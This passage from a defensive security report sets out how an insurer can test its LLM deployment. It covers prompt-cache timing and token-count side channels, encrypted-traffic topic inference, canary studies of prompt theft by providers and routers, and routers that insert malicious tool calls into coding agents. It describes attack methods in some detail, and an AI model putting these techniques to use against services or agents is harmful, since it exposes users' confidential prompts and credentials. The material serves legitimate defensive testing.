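The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. An evaluator who sends ten emails ten times each has run 100 trials, but if the wording largely decides the result, the evidence is closer to that from ten trials, and the leak rate could be as high as 26%. The calculation also covers only attacks like those in the test. A skilled attacker looks for an unusual email that works, and testing any number of ordinary emails can't rule out that one exists. The evaluator should therefore report the number of trials, the number of different wordings, and the method used to choose them.

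The insurer can test some exits without statistics. Once the portal's code no longer loads outside images, the evaluator can confirm this by checking the code and running the program that always produces forbidden output. The result will not depend on how persuasive an email is. The insurer can then use its larger test runs for exits it has to leave open, such as the assistant's ability to write to customers.

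## Testing whether requests leak through shared hardware or encrypted traffic

An outsider can learn something about the insurer's prompts without seeing their text, either by timing a shared model server's replies to the outsider's own requests or by watching the sizes of encrypted packets sent to and from the provider. Both leaks come from features that make models cheaper or more pleasant to use, so providers are reluctant to turn those features off.

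### Why model servers share work between requests

To produce one token, a GPU (the processor that runs the model) has to read the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic for a single request. The server therefore handles many requests in a batch and reads the weights once for all of them.

The server also avoids repeating work. For every token in a prompt, the model computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which it uses when it processes later tokens. They depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that open with the same 2,000 tokens have the same keys and values for that opening. The server stores them in a key-value (KV) cache and can skip that part of the computation when a later prompt has exactly the same opening.

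In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) cites speed-ups from caching of 1.5 to 10 times on GPUs and notes that OpenAI and Google charge 90% less for cached tokens on some models. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) tested vLLM 0.26.0 and found that a cached prompt took about 22% as long as an uncached one.

That difference lets one customer detect another's prompt. The first customer must already have the prompt's text to measure it, so the simplest attack only confirms a suspicion, such as that a competitor uses a leaked system prompt.

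### The 2025 audit of commercial APIs

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this leak. They collected reply times for prompts that should match a cached opening and for new random prompts that should not. They then compared the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

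D = maxₜ |F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)|

F_hit(t) is the share of replies in the first set that began within time t, and F_miss(t) is the same share for the second. Unlike a comparison of averages, this test can also detect a change in the spread of the times. The researchers reported caching only if chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 100 million tests.

Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of those shared the cache between customers. After the researchers reported this to the providers, at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing the cache between organisations.

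Direct customers of the large providers now seem better protected. In tests from November and December 2025, Fahey found no sharing between separate accounts at OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks. Sharing persists where an intermediary serves many customers through one provider account, and sometimes between teams within one company.

### A timing test with invented numbers

Suppose the evaluator has two test accounts on a shared model server. In each of 25 trials, the first account sends a new random prompt and the second then sends the same prompt once. Replies to the second account start after 100 milliseconds (ms) on average. Replies to another 25 prompts that nobody has sent before start after 160 ms on average. Both sets of times have a standard deviation of 40 ms.

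The standard error of the difference is √(40²/25 + 40²/25), or about 11 ms. The 60 ms gap is over five standard errors, which is strong evidence of a shared cache, though a comparison of averages would still narrowly miss the one-in-100-million threshold. An evaluator testing one server can accept evidence of this strength. Auditing 17 providers at several levels of sharing involves many more tests, so it requires more protection against false alarms.

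Every trial needs a new prompt because the evaluator's own request also fills the cache. Repeating a prompt would produce a fast reply even on a server with perfect isolation. The evaluator should also alternate the two kinds of trial so that a busy period slows both equally.

Real services are much noisier than this:

- **Network noise:** with a standard deviation of 200 ms, the standard error rises to 57 ms and the same gap is barely one standard error. The evaluator would need 625 trials of each kind to recover the original precision.
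- **Routing:** a provider may spread requests over many machines with separate caches. If only half of the matching prompts reach the right machine, the average gap falls to 30 ms, about 2.3 standard errors.
- **Batching:** a request may wait for others ahead of it, and the wait can exceed the time that the cache saves. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) finds that the strength of the signal depends on load, hardware, the size of the model and the length of the shared opening. A result from a quiet evening may not hold on a busy morning.

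Fahey's measurements show that timing can mislead even with 250 pairs of samples per test. When one Groq account repeated its own prompts, the cached replies took longer on average than uncached ones (0.77 seconds against 0.46). Between separate Groq accounts, chance alone had a 0.8% probability of producing the timing difference. An evaluator using the common 5% threshold would have reported a leak, although Groq's usage records showed no sharing.

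### Reading the provider's token count

Many providers state in each reply how many input tokens came from the cache, because the customer pays less for them. Where this count is available, it is a better test than timing. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, used it to trace where intermediaries and gateways merge their customers' identities. Their test needs four requests, shown here for two of the insurer's departments:

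| Request | Sender | Prompt | Cached tokens if shared | Cached tokens if separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims | New random text A | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Marketing | A | 1,408 | 0 |
| 3 | Claims | A | 1,408 | 1,408 |
| 4 | Marketing | New random text B | 0 | 0 |

The third request checks whether the cache was working. If it returns zero, the test is inconclusive, because the provider may never have stored the prompt or may have sent the request to another machine. The prompt must also be long enough to be cached, with minimums of 256 and 1,024 tokens on the services that Sun and colleagues observed. Anthropic's API caches a prompt only when the request enables caching.

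The table uses real figures. Using a single provider account, Sun and colleagues found the shared pattern in all five gateways they tested, including LiteLLM, with OpenAI and again with Anthropic, though the Anthropic counts were slightly different. None of the gateways gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. Three selected a credential separately for each request, so adding more credentials would spread each customer's prompts over more shared caches.

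A separate API key may not be enough for the insurer's claims department either. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, so two keys within one organisation still share a cache. Anthropic separates them by workspace on its own API, but only by organisation through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. The claims gateway would therefore need its own OpenAI organisation, which a customer has to request, or its own Anthropic workspace, of which each organisation can have at most 100. After the change, the evaluator repeats the four requests.

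### Shared accounts behind an intermediary

Fahey's study covered OpenRouter, an intermediary that offers many providers' models through one account. By default, OpenRouter called the providers with its own credentials, and customers with separate OpenRouter accounts shared caches at all three providers that had kept direct customers' caches separate. Tests between accounts found cached text every time at Groq but only 4.8% of the time at OpenAI. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider keys.

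Fahey reported this to OpenRouter in November 2025. Sun and colleagues still found it the following summer. They listed 28 popular models on OpenRouter before testing any, and found sharing on at least one route for 12 of them. One showed no sharing on the route tested, 11 gave inconclusive results and four went untested. The 12 models carried 33.7% of the traffic to the listed models, but the share that leaked may be smaller because other routes to the same models may be isolated.

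Intermediaries can also buy from one another. In one test with two linked gateways, the outer one kept the customers apart, but the inner one replaced their identities with its own, so they shared a cache again. An evaluator could look for such links by sending the first and third requests through one reseller and the others through another. Cache counts that show sharing would suggest that both resellers use the same provider account. A count of zero would not rule out a link, because the two might use different routes.

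### How much text an attacker could recover

An attacker who knows how a cached prompt begins can try to guess the rest word by word, keeping each candidate that raises the cached-token count. Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive words this way on a live service without errors, but they had planted the text themselves and gave the guessing program only four options for each word. Even with these simplifications, the full experiment took 258 requests, about half of them to rule out that the attacker's own guesses had filled the cache.

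The researchers calculate that guessing the same eight words from a 2,048-word dictionary would take 98,370 requests. Many services also report cached tokens in blocks of 128, which hides the results of most single-word guesses. The researchers found no live service from which they could reliably extract arbitrary text. Laboratory attacks have done much better. *Governing the KV Cache* cites one that identified cached prompts on SGLang at least 99% of the time, but the attacker chose from a known list, and the server did not carry a commercial provider's traffic.

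For the insurer, this makes it far more plausible that someone confirms a known document than that someone reads an unknown claim.

### What encrypted packets reveal

Someone watching the network needs no account with the provider. Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but adds only a constant amount to the length of each message:

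size(encrypted) = size(original) + C

An observer of the encrypted traffic sees a sequence of lengths and pauses that depends on the model's answer. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct plausible versions of the answer.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tried only to identify a question's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted traffic and trained three kinds of classifier on it. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so the classifiers could not succeed just by memorising the traffic from particular questions.

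The researchers scored the classifiers on precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) and recall (the share of conversations on the topic that are flagged). On a measure combining the two, where random guessing scores about 50%, the best classifier exceeded 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The paper's text gives the threshold as 98%, but four of the 17 scores in its table are slightly lower. Sizes revealed much more about the topic than timing did. For Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100.0% from sizes alone and 64.3% from timing alone.

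The most alarming result is McDonald and Bar Or's projection that, if one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, an observer could find 5–20% of those conversations on 17 models without any false alarms. But even if the test had included all 11,716 unrelated questions, zero false alarms would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about one in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary conversations would produce two or three false alarms, and the observer would have at most a one-in-five chance of catching the one conversation on the topic, so most alarms could be false. McDonald and Bar Or also advise a conservative reading.

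The study covers one topic and single questions. Real conversations could be harder to classify because of their variety, or easier because they have several turns. The study's classifiers improved with more training data, which a government or internet provider could collect.

The researchers notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some others declined or never replied. All the published scores predate the fixes, and the insurer's provider has probably replaced the models since, so the evaluator needs new measurements.

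The evaluator records the staging gateway's traffic while it streams answers to two sets of invented questions, such as suspected fraud and ordinary roof damage. If a simple classifier trained on these recordings can tell which set new questions belong to, the traffic reveals the topic. The evaluator should repeat the test on traffic between a handler's laptop and the portal, because someone on the handler's home network can tell who asked. An observer beyond the gateway can't easily do so, since all handlers share its address.

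### Separating data on the GPU

Timing and packet sizes give indirect clues about a request, but a fault in the model server can put one customer's data into another's answer. In 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a caching bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats.

In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a similar failure. They used a known remote code execution flaw in an old version of vLLM to replace the function that finds each request's cached keys and values. The altered function always returned the first request's keys and values. When two test users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, the model greeted both as Alice.

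The GIFT defence encrypts each user's prompt with a separate key, so the model server handles only encrypted text. A small trusted program controls the GPU, decrypts the data there and records which user owns each part of the GPU's memory. Before the GPU runs an operation, the program checks a prepared rule that describes where the operation moves data. It refuses operations that would mix two users' data, and encrypts each result with its owner's key.

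GIFT reduced vLLM's throughput by up to 4.1%. A version that also uses confidential computing to protect prompts from the machine's operator reduced it by up to 10.7%, mostly because the hardware encrypts the link between processor and GPU. The actual slowdown may be larger, because the researchers don't list reuse of prompt openings among the optimisations they switched on. A provider that stopped sharing between users would also lose the savings from that reuse.

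GIFT is still a research system. Engineers have to prepare some of the rules by hand, and users' devices have to encrypt the prompts. The insurer can test for the underlying fault without GIFT. The evaluator sends several hundred simultaneous requests from two accounts, with a different made-up phrase in each account's requests, and searches every answer for the other account's phrase.

### Comparing the remedies

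| Remedy | Cache leaks | Traffic analysis | Mixed-up data | Measured cost or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each customer | Prevents them | No effect | No effect | 2.29 to 3.14 times the prompt cost in a simulation |
| Separate caches, with public openings shared | Protects private text | No effect | No effect | 1.7–2.5% higher cost in the same simulation |
| Random padding of streamed answers | No effect | Weakens it | No effect | Lowered one classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9% |
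| Dedicated hardware | Prevents them between companies | No effect | Prevents it between companies | Not measured in these studies |
| GIFT | Excludes timing leaks from its aims | No effect | Prevents it | Up to 4.1% of vLLM's throughput, or 10.7% with confidential computing |

Sharing the cache for the public openings of prompts saves a lot of computation, because many prompts begin with the same long instructions and tool descriptions, which are not secret. Separation must then start before the first private token, and at the edge of a block if the provider reports cached tokens in blocks.

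vLLM already lets a request carry a salt, a value that separates its cache entries from those with a different salt. *Governing the KV Cache* warns that vLLM's cache does not otherwise distinguish callers. The insurer's gateway should calculate the salt from the caller's verified identity and a secret, because a caller who could choose the salt could copy another department's. The evaluator should also inspect the requests that leave the gateway. In Sun and colleagues' tests, LiteLLM's chat route dropped a similar field that callers had set to keep their caches apart.

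Padding weakens traffic analysis but doesn't stop it, because an observer can still see the timing. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered the attack's score on one OpenAI model only from 98.2% to 94.8%, although it worked much better for most of the other models tested. Adding fake packets had a similar effect on the OpenAI model and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. The insurer could instead turn off streaming, which leaves an observer only the total length and duration. A 400-token answer generated at 50 tokens a second would then appear all at once after eight seconds, a delay handlers may accept for sensitive claims but not for every question.

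Dedicated hardware makes sense for a company that can keep it busy. At an assumed $3 an hour, one GPU costs $2,160 for a 30-day month, even if the insurer uses only a tenth of its capacity. Dedicated hardware also does not separate the insurer's own departments from each other.

### Who should run these tests

Intermediaries and companies that serve models to many customers should run the cache tests after every routing change, because one mistake can expose all their customers to one another. Their customers can run the four-request test in a few minutes and should do so before sending confidential documents through a shared account.

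A company with its own model server needs the test if some departments must not know what others are working on. At a law firm or an investment bank, an employee who confirms that another team has a certain document could learn of a secret deal. The insurer has less at stake, but a salt for each department is easy enough to be worth adding anyway.

Traffic analysis matters most to people whose choice of topic could endanger them, such as journalists, patients and political dissidents, especially where a government controls the network. Most of the insurer's conversations concern claims, as an observer would expect. The insurer should first close the open retrieval index, which gives any employee the actual text, and then test the traffic of its fraud investigators and of anyone handling medical claims from home.

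## Testing what outside providers and intermediaries do with prompts

The provider that runs the model receives the whole text of a prompt, as does every router or reseller that carries it, whereas cache timings and packet sizes give an outsider only clues. The insurer can't inspect those companies' servers, so its evaluator reads what each company promises, plants fake secrets in test prompts to see whether anyone uses them, and asks for proof of which software handles a request.

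### What Zero Data Retention promises

Many providers offer Zero Data Retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts and answers after processing a request. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, calls ZDR "a promise, not a control". His employer, GitGuardian, sells software that finds leaked secrets, but the description is accurate because customers can't see whether a provider keeps the promise.

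The promise binds only the company that receives the request. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026) points out that a request sent via a router often passes through several companies before it reaches the model.

OpenRouter, the intermediary whose customers shared caches, lets customers restrict requests to zero-data-retention (ZDR) endpoints by setting `provider.zdr` to `true`. Setting `provider.data_collection` to `"deny"` excludes providers that may store data, but the default is `"allow"`. Opting out of training excludes only providers that train on prompts, so providers that store prompts without training on them can still receive requests. To test the ZDR setting, the evaluator turns it on and requests a model that has no ZDR endpoint. OpenRouter should return an error.

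Prompts stored by intermediaries can reach outsiders. Dexter (2026), in *Исследователь купил 6 ТБ данных Anthropic Claude с китайского LLM-маршрутизатора*, reports that a researcher bought six terabytes of Claude traffic from a Chinese LLM router and found that it contained access keys for Xiaomi, Huawei and government bodies. A month later, Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, described an intermediary that had exposed private chats and business documents.

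### Dragos's two million planted secrets

From July to November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. HD Moore, its chief research officer, published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). Each prompt carried its own canaries, which Cornelißen's *Dragos* (2026) lists as AWS keys, host names, web links and passwords that existed nowhere else. The AWS keys worked but opened only empty accounts, so anyone who tried one gained nothing and revealed which prompt they had read.

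Dragos found intruders at three providers, which it has not named. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the earliest break-in began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, Dragos sent one provider a couple of hundred AWS keys during a few short periods in late October, each key in only one request, and the intruder took every request. The provider had rejected some of them before any model ran, so the intruder must have been copying traffic close to where requests arrived.

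The thief tested some keys within hours, searched the empty accounts for files and more secrets, and tried to add users and create keys for AWS's model service, making tens of thousands of AWS calls in the process. On 1 November, the thief used ARTEX only to check which stolen keys still worked. Other attackers had used this penetration-testing program to look for gateways. One attacker probably broke into two of the providers, having used secrets from both on a single rented server.

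At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag. If the intruders there also copied requests as they arrived, the providers could have kept their ZDR promise and still lost the data. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, adds that the providers handled real customers' requests alongside the planted ones, and that Dragos considers it almost certain the attackers copied those too.

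### Leaks that needed no break-in

Dragos also caught sellers reading prompts on an inference marketplace, where each request goes to the reseller with the lowest price. The sellers listed models at low prices and turned on request logging. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts, manually tried to log in to Dragos's test servers, and tried several AWS keys from the same machine.

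Dragos had sent one of those keys through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. That router has since told Dragos that it stopped. When Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, it found several hundred systems it could not identify, and one seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. An evaluator who had vetted only the router would have missed all of this. The insurer should therefore ask any router to list every company that can receive the insurer's prompts, and to give notice before the list changes.

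In another case, a Chinese AI lab fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. These included about two-thirds of the requests with a ZDR or "no data collection" flag, so the flags evidently made little difference. Prompts to US companies that resell the lab's models set off the same fetches, so choosing a US host did not keep the links from the lab.

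Dragos's report does not name this lab. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) and Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) both relay a Reuters report in which Dragos identified the lab as MiniMax, so they count as one source. OpenRouter had already warned customers by email that third parties may have read prompts to MiniMax's models, according to 송's *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (2026). It based the warning on a researcher's test, in which someone opened test links 40 to 130 hours after the researcher sent them.

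On 24 November, MiniMax explained that its security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ZDR requests, stored them in security logs and opened some automatically. MiniMax has deleted the stored links and turned the system off on the forwarding routes it has confirmed. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties, apart from the visits to links.

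An automatic scanner would explain most of the visits, but not two of the observations. A program on another company's cloud tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in prompts to the lab's models. And 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted the link in it to a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Three desktops and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. The News International reports that MiniMax did not comment on either observation.

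Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so The Hacker News concludes that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But a log of links like the one MiniMax described would have been enough to reveal the full link. Leaking such a log would still be serious, because some links, such as those that reset a password or open a shared file, work for anyone who has them.

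### How the companies responded

In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers, withdrawn zero data retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, and notified all customers who might be affected. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems and is adapting Dragos's method so that it can keep testing. Endpoints that lost ZDR status must pass validation to regain it, which suggests that many had received it on the provider's word.

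By 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed. They may not be the three where Dragos found intruders, since OpenRouter acted on its own investigations and Dragos had also reported providers that ignored privacy settings. OpenRouter links to notices from Together, Phala and Novita. Novita's notice is about MiniMax requests. The title of Together's notice refers to prompt leakage in June and July, so some of the affected requests predate Dragos's test.

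Atlas Cloud, a reseller, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax. It told users of three MiniMax models on its platform to treat every secret they had sent as exposed and replace it. This is sensible advice even for customers who have seen no misuse, because replacing a key is much less trouble than finding out later that someone had it.

### What a canary can and cannot prove

When someone uses a canary key that appeared in only one prompt, that prompt leaked somewhere between the sender and the model. If the prompt went directly to a provider, the leak was probably at the provider. If it went through a router, the key alone can't show which company leaked it. The IP address that tried the key doesn't identify the thief either, because the thief may have sold the key or used a rented machine.

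A visit to a link is weaker evidence than a login attempt, because search features and malware scanners open links automatically. One large US provider kept visiting a link for more than two months after Dragos sent it in a single request to the provider's search service. The visits show that the provider kept the link, but not that anyone read the prompt.

An unused canary does little to show that a prompt was not stolen or stored. A thief may want documents rather than keys, recognise the canary, or save it for later, and a provider that quietly stores prompts for training has no reason to try a password. Unfetched links are similarly weak evidence about what the Chinese lab did with the prompts containing them. Dragos's results also can't be used to calculate how often providers in general lose data, because Dragos chose which services to test and when.

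### Running a lawful canary test

The insurer can run a small version of the study without attacking anyone:

1. Read the terms of each provider and router, and ask in writing about anything that might forbid test prompts. The test needs only ordinary requests from the insurer's own accounts.
2. Open a separate cloud account with nothing in it, and create keys that have no permissions. Dragos's thieves tried to add users, so an empty account isn't enough if its keys can create things. The account's log will still record each attempt to use a key.
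3. Write invented claims and put a new key and a new link in each. Record the time, model, route and privacy settings of every request.
4. Ask only for a summary, with search and tools turned off, so that answering the prompt gives nobody a reason to open the link.
5. Send some of the prompts only to the insurer's own model server. If someone uses one of those canaries, the leak is inside the insurer.
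6. Send the rest directly to the provider and through each router, with and without the ZDR flag.
7. Watch for at least three months. Keep the links out of chats and tickets, which may open them to show a preview.
8. If someone uses a canary, tell the companies on that route and replace any real secrets that went the same way. Do not probe the visitor's machine, which the insurer has no permission to test.

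If a thief reads 1% of prompts and tries every canary they find, 299 prompts give a 95% chance of at least one signal, by the same calculation as in the prompt-injection tests. If the thief tries only one canary in ten, the signal rate falls to 0.1% of prompts, and the same chance takes 2,995 prompts.

The calculation assumes that each prompt has an independent chance of theft, but Dragos's largest case involved every request in a few short periods. An evaluator who sent all 299 prompts in one afternoon could miss that kind of theft. If the prompts were spread evenly over 30 days, one would go out about every 2.4 hours, and a one-hour theft would have about a 42% chance of including one. If the test detects no theft, the evaluator should report an upper limit on the leak rate that applies only to thieves who use what they find.

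### Routers that change the answer

Because the provider's encryption ends at the router, the router can alter an answer as well as read it. It decrypts the answer, then encrypts either the original or an altered version for the customer. The customer's software checks that the message came from the router and wasn't changed on the way, so it doesn't detect changes made by the router itself.

Tampering with a chat answer may only produce a wrong sentence, but an agent carries out the tool calls it receives. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that a coding agent's tools run on the developer's machine, so a tool call from a dishonest router runs with the developer's permissions. The router might replace the name of a software package with a similar name that belongs to an attacker. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) adds that file edits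 and dependency changes also pass through the router.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, 2026) tested LLM routers for malicious behavior. The researchers bought access to 28 paid routers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify and collected 400 free ones from public communities, according to *The Cost of Proxies* (2026). They examined the tool calls that came back and planted AWS credentials in their requests. Nine routers inserted malicious code into tool calls, one of them paid and eight free, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. Seventeen routers touched the AWS credentials, and one moved cryptocurrency out of a wallet whose private key the researchers had planted.

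The nine routers are 2.1% of the sample, but the sample came from markets that a careful company would avoid, so the figure is weak evidence about established routers. The results also don't show that paid routers are safer. The nine include one of the 28 paid routers (3.6%) and 2.0% of the free ones, but one paid case is too few for a meaningful comparison.

The researchers also built their own malicious router and used it to test three defences that a customer can install. The first blocks any tool call that a written policy doesn't allow. The second screens answers for anything unusual. The third keeps a log that nobody can edit later, which helps investigators but doesn't stop attacks. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the screening caught 89.0% of plain injections but only about half of those designed to evade it.

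A policy is the better choice for the insurer, whose assistant needs few tools. The earlier test with a substitute gateway shows whether the portal enforces a policy. A policy can still allow a permitted call whose contents have been altered, such as a letter to the right customer with the wrong bank account number. If a provider signed each answer, the insurer could detect any change, but the researchers found no major provider that does this.

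### Confidential computing and remote attestation

A provider or router can also limit what its own staff are able to read. Confidential computing runs software in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator should be unable to read. This helps the customer only if it can check that the right software is running there. Remote attestation is the procedure for checking. In the design by Wang and Tian, it works as follows:

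1. The customer decides which versions of the program it trusts and keeps a list of their measurements. A measurement is a hash of the software that the machine loads.
2. The customer's software sends the server a new random number, so that the server cannot reuse an old reply.
3. The hardware produces a signed statement containing that number, the measurement of the running program and the program's public keys.
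4. The customer's software checks that the signature leads back to the hardware's maker, that the number is the one it sent, and that the measurement is on its list.
5. The customer's software sets up an encrypted connection using one of those public keys. Only the measured program has the matching private key, so only it can decrypt the prompt.

The evaluator should test whether the insurer's software performs these checks. On the staging copy, the evaluator removes the current measurement from the list, then restores it and replays a signed statement from the day before. The software should refuse to send the prompt in both cases. The evaluator also checks that the encrypted connection ends inside the protected program. If it ends at an ordinary web server in front of that program, the operator can read everything before it reaches the protected memory.

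### The NEAR AI intrusion

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. NEAR AI sells access to models that it runs in protected memory with the model server SGLang. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder took over one server through a remote code execution flaw in SGLang. On 8 November, the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in the confidential mode. NEAR AI does not report evidence that the intruder did so.

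The protection did its job of keeping data from the machine's operator, but SGLang has to read a prompt to answer it, and the intruder was running code inside SGLang's environment. Attestation probably wouldn't have detected the intrusion either, because it measures a program as it loads, and that measurement doesn't change if someone later exploits a flaw in the program.

The intruder also moved from that server to other systems. They downloaded the account details of about 100 users from a system behind a discontinued chat product, and obtained chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents that ran outside the protected environment. Logs exposed two customers' API keys. None of this data had hardware protection, so a customer who checked only the attestation would not have known it was at risk.

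NEAR AI fixed the flaw on all its servers and now applies the same security analysis to the model server as to the protected environment. Attestation can help customers after such a fix because the measurement identifies the exact build. Once the insurer removes the vulnerable version from its list, its software will reject any server that still runs it. This works only if someone at the insurer follows the advisories and updates the list.

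### Signed records of a request's path

Attestation can also make a router's records more believable. In Wang and Tian's design, a small attested program chooses the provider and writes the billing log. The router's ordinary systems still check accounts and carry traffic, but they handle prompts only in encrypted form.

With each request, the customer sends a contract that specifies the permitted routes, which of them the program may try first, which failures allow it to switch to another, how many attempts it may make, and the agreed prices. The program follows only rules that both the customer's contract and the router's policy allow. Suppose the insurer permits provider A first and provider B only after a timeout at A. An answer from B is then unacceptable if the program tried B first, if A rejected the request outright, or if the program reached B at an unapproved address.

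When the answer is complete, the program signs a record of the route, the token counts, the charge and a hash of the answer. The customer's software calculates the hash of what it received and compares the two, so the router can't change the answer on the way back. It also recalculates the charge:

β = [λᵢ(nᵢ − n꜀) + λ꜀n꜀ + λₒnₒ] / 1,000,000

Here nᵢ is the number of input tokens, n꜀ the number of those read from the cache, and nₒ the number of output tokens. Each λ is the price per million tokens of the corresponding kind. With 12,000 input tokens, 8,000 of them cached, 500 output tokens and assumed prices of $2, $0.20 and $10, the charge is $0.0146.

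In controlled tests with one request at a time, the extra software added about 0.4 milliseconds of latency at the 95th percentile. A prototype on AWS completed 30 live requests, but each had only one permitted route, so the researchers tested fallback only in the laboratory. The router can also withhold the record, so the customer may show an answer as it arrives but should wait for the record before doing anything irreversible, such as approving a payment.

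The record has two larger gaps. It takes its token count from the provider, and it shows which model the program requested but not which one the provider ran.

### Testing for a substituted model

Without the provider's cooperation, the insurer can only compare behaviour. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays (another name for routers) that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They chose factual questions that the real model answers correctly and several cheaper models get wrong, then sent them to each relay and to the official API at about the same time. The timing matters because the official model's behaviour can change too.

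Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave significantly different answers for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. The difference between the price groups could be chance (p = 0.07). When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, seven switched between showing a significant difference and not showing one. Passing the test once is therefore weak evidence that a relay would pass it a month later.

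Different answers don't prove that a relay substituted another model, because hidden instructions, changed settings or stored answers could have the same effect. Substitution is also harder to detect if the relay uses a cheaper model for only some requests. Suppose the real model answers 95% of 200 questions correctly and the cheaper one 30%. A relay that substitutes the cheaper model for a fifth of requests would score about 82%, a gap of more than four standard errors. If it did so for one request in 20, it would score about 92%, only 1.3 standard errors below the real model, and the test would probably not detect it.

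Wu and colleagues found other problems that are easier to test for. In the first round, four relays returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools, but none did so in the second. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. The charges matched the listed prices at all six services where the researchers could see a balance, including one of the five that reported extra tokens. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, 60,000 extra tokens would add 30 cents to each request. The evaluator should therefore check token counts against the official API's, as well as checking the price.

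One study of relays confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 answers. This doesn't contradict the study of 428 routers, because the two tested under different conditions. The relays in the first study accepted cards or PayPal and had English websites, and the test prompts contained no credentials to steal and involved no tool use. A relay that detects tests or attacks only valuable targets would also have passed.

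### Direct contract, router or self-hosting

| Arrangement | Who can read prompts | What the insurer can test | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | Provider | Use of canaries; charges against reported tokens | Deletion, the provider's security, and which model ran |
| Router | Router, provider and any undisclosed reseller | The same, plus answers and token counts against the official API | Every company on the route |
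| Attested service | The measured program, and anyone who breaks into it | The program's identity | The hardware and the program's code |
| Self-hosting | The insurer's administrators, and anyone who breaks in | Nearly everything | The developers of the model and the server software |

Among outside services, Dragos recommends contracting directly with the company that runs the model because this exposes prompts the least, according to anoni.net, although a breach or a data-sharing agreement could still expose them. Customers who need a router should choose the providers behind it themselves and avoid reseller marketplaces. A router is reasonable for public text, or for comparing many models before choosing one. It is unsuitable for claim documents, because each extra company adds a risk of theft that the insurer can detect only if the thief is careless.

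If the insurer hosts the model itself, its prompts no longer pass through those companies, but it has to find and patch flaws like the one at NEAR AI. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks that for most teams, self-hosting makes sense only for their most sensitive work. Similarly, Taiwan's government bars staff from giving generative AI confidential or personal information, with an exception for closed models on its own premises. The exception depends on how the material is classified, and someone must first confirm that the environment is secure.

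The insurer already has a model server, so it can keep medical claims and fraud investigations there and send routine questions to one provider under a direct contract. No prompt should include passwords or private links. The gateway's fallback rule must also change so that it never sends either medical claims or fraud investigations to the provider. To test the change, the evaluator stops the staging model server and asks about an invented medical claim. The handler should see an error message.

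## Checking detection, ranking findings and deciding when the work is done

If the insurer keeps its sensitive claims on its own model server, nobody else will notice a break-in there. The evaluator therefore harmlessly imitates an intruder's actions and measures how long the insurer's staff take to notice and stop them. The remaining work is to decide which findings matter most, when to stop testing and when to start again.

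### Staging an intruder's actions

An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes simulated attacks in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA got into two organisations. A water facility quickly isolated the testers, but a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. The evaluator should therefore record when the alert appeared, when a person responded and when the access stopped working.

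The staged actions resemble what intruders did in the three cases that Microsoft investigated:

| Action | Harmless way to stage it | Expected signal |
|---|---|---|
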